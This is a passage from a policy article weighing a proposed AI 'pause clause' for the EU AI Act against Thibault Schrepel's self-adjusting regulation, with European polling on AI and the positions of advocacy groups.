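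It is reasonable to be suspicious of talk about distant catastrophe, because a company can use it to look responsible while lobbying against duties that would cost it money today. Attention is also scarce, since forty safety specialists preparing for a rogue model cannot also examine how a chatbot treats teenagers. But the break-in at Hugging Face did happen, and people harmed by an attack on a hospital would have rights too. The dispute is mostly about priorities, and legislators could ease it by promising, when they propose a pause clause, not to postpone the high-risk rules again.

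Rights groups might also ask for the clause to cover threats to fundamental rights, which the illustrative text leaves out. Adding them would win some support on the left and probably lose more on the right. It would also make the trigger much less precise, because officials can more easily test whether a model breaks into a network than whether it endangers free expression.

Groups concerned with extreme risks also want different things. PauseAI wants a general halt, while Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the EU still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation, among other things.

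### What Europeans tell pollsters

Both sides claim public support, but the best European surveys cover other questions about AI, and the answers don't show whether people support a pause. Interviewers for a 2024 Eurobarometer, the EU's official opinion survey, spoke to about 26,000 people across all member states. More than 60 per cent viewed robots and AI at work positively, and 84 per cent thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency.

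The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries in early 2025. About half of Italians and Greeks were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. Across all the countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States. This helps the case for giving Brussels more power over AI, but it does not show that people would accept losing a tool they use.

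In January 2025 YouGov polled about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. Sixty per cent favoured banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87 per cent would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. This is limited evidence of support for an EU pause clause, because Britain is outside the EU, a campaign group paid for the poll, and a permanent ban differs from a 30-day suspension of one model. A more useful poll would ask people in several EU countries whether they would give up a model for a month if experts found that it could help criminals attack hospitals.

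### Laws that adjust themselves

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, offers the main alternative to a pause clause. He wrote his essay for The Regulatory Review against Draghi's proposal to pause the rules, but his reasoning applies to any legislation on AI. He calls a "future-proof" AI Act an illusion. The Act's first structure already failed when ChatGPT appeared, and Schrepel expects technology to make the new one fail as well.

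He also thinks the current ways of revising the Act are too weak, because nobody continuously monitors its effects, delegated acts are slow and often political, and the Commission controls most of the process. He proposes that companies report machine-readable data so that officials could follow the law's effects as they happen. Besides the threshold for reported incidents mentioned earlier, he suggests one for small firms' compliance costs. Exceeding either would oblige the EU to revise the law.

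Schrepel's approach has an advantage over a pause clause because it can justify loosening a rule as well as tightening it. If the data showed that a duty cost small companies a great deal and prevented few incidents, that would be a reason to loosen it. The approach could also have supplied better evidence for the Omnibus debate, in which companies and rights groups argued about burdens that hardly anyone had measured.

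It is much weaker against sudden danger. Suppose incident reports pass the threshold on 1 March. Even if the Commission proposed a change the same day and legislators moved as fast as they did on the Omnibus, the new rule would arrive in November.

Parliament and the Council also cannot legally oblige their successors to pass an amendment. They can require the Commission to report and to consider a proposal, as Article 112 already does, or let it adjust non-essential details by delegated act. A law could therefore adjust itself only in such details, unless legislators had written the alternative rules into it in advance.

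The Commission tried an early version of this idea in the Omnibus. It wanted the high-risk rules to start a set period after it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies planning a product want to know when a duty begins, which is harder when the date depends on events. Schrepel's thresholds and the trigger in a pause clause would face the same objection.

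Supporters of the two ideas would compete for the same scarce legislative time, and they disagree about what the problem is. Schrepel worries most about rules that stay rigid while technology changes, whereas advocates of a pause worry about a model that does harm before any rule can change. But an adaptive law could include a pause power for emergencies. A rise in reported incidents would prompt the Scientific Panel to examine the models involved, which could lead to a suspension. Within six months of each suspension, the Commission would have to report on whether the ordinary rules needed tightening. If the data showed that pauses cost a lot and prevented little harm, the same mechanism would require legislators to reconsider the pause power.
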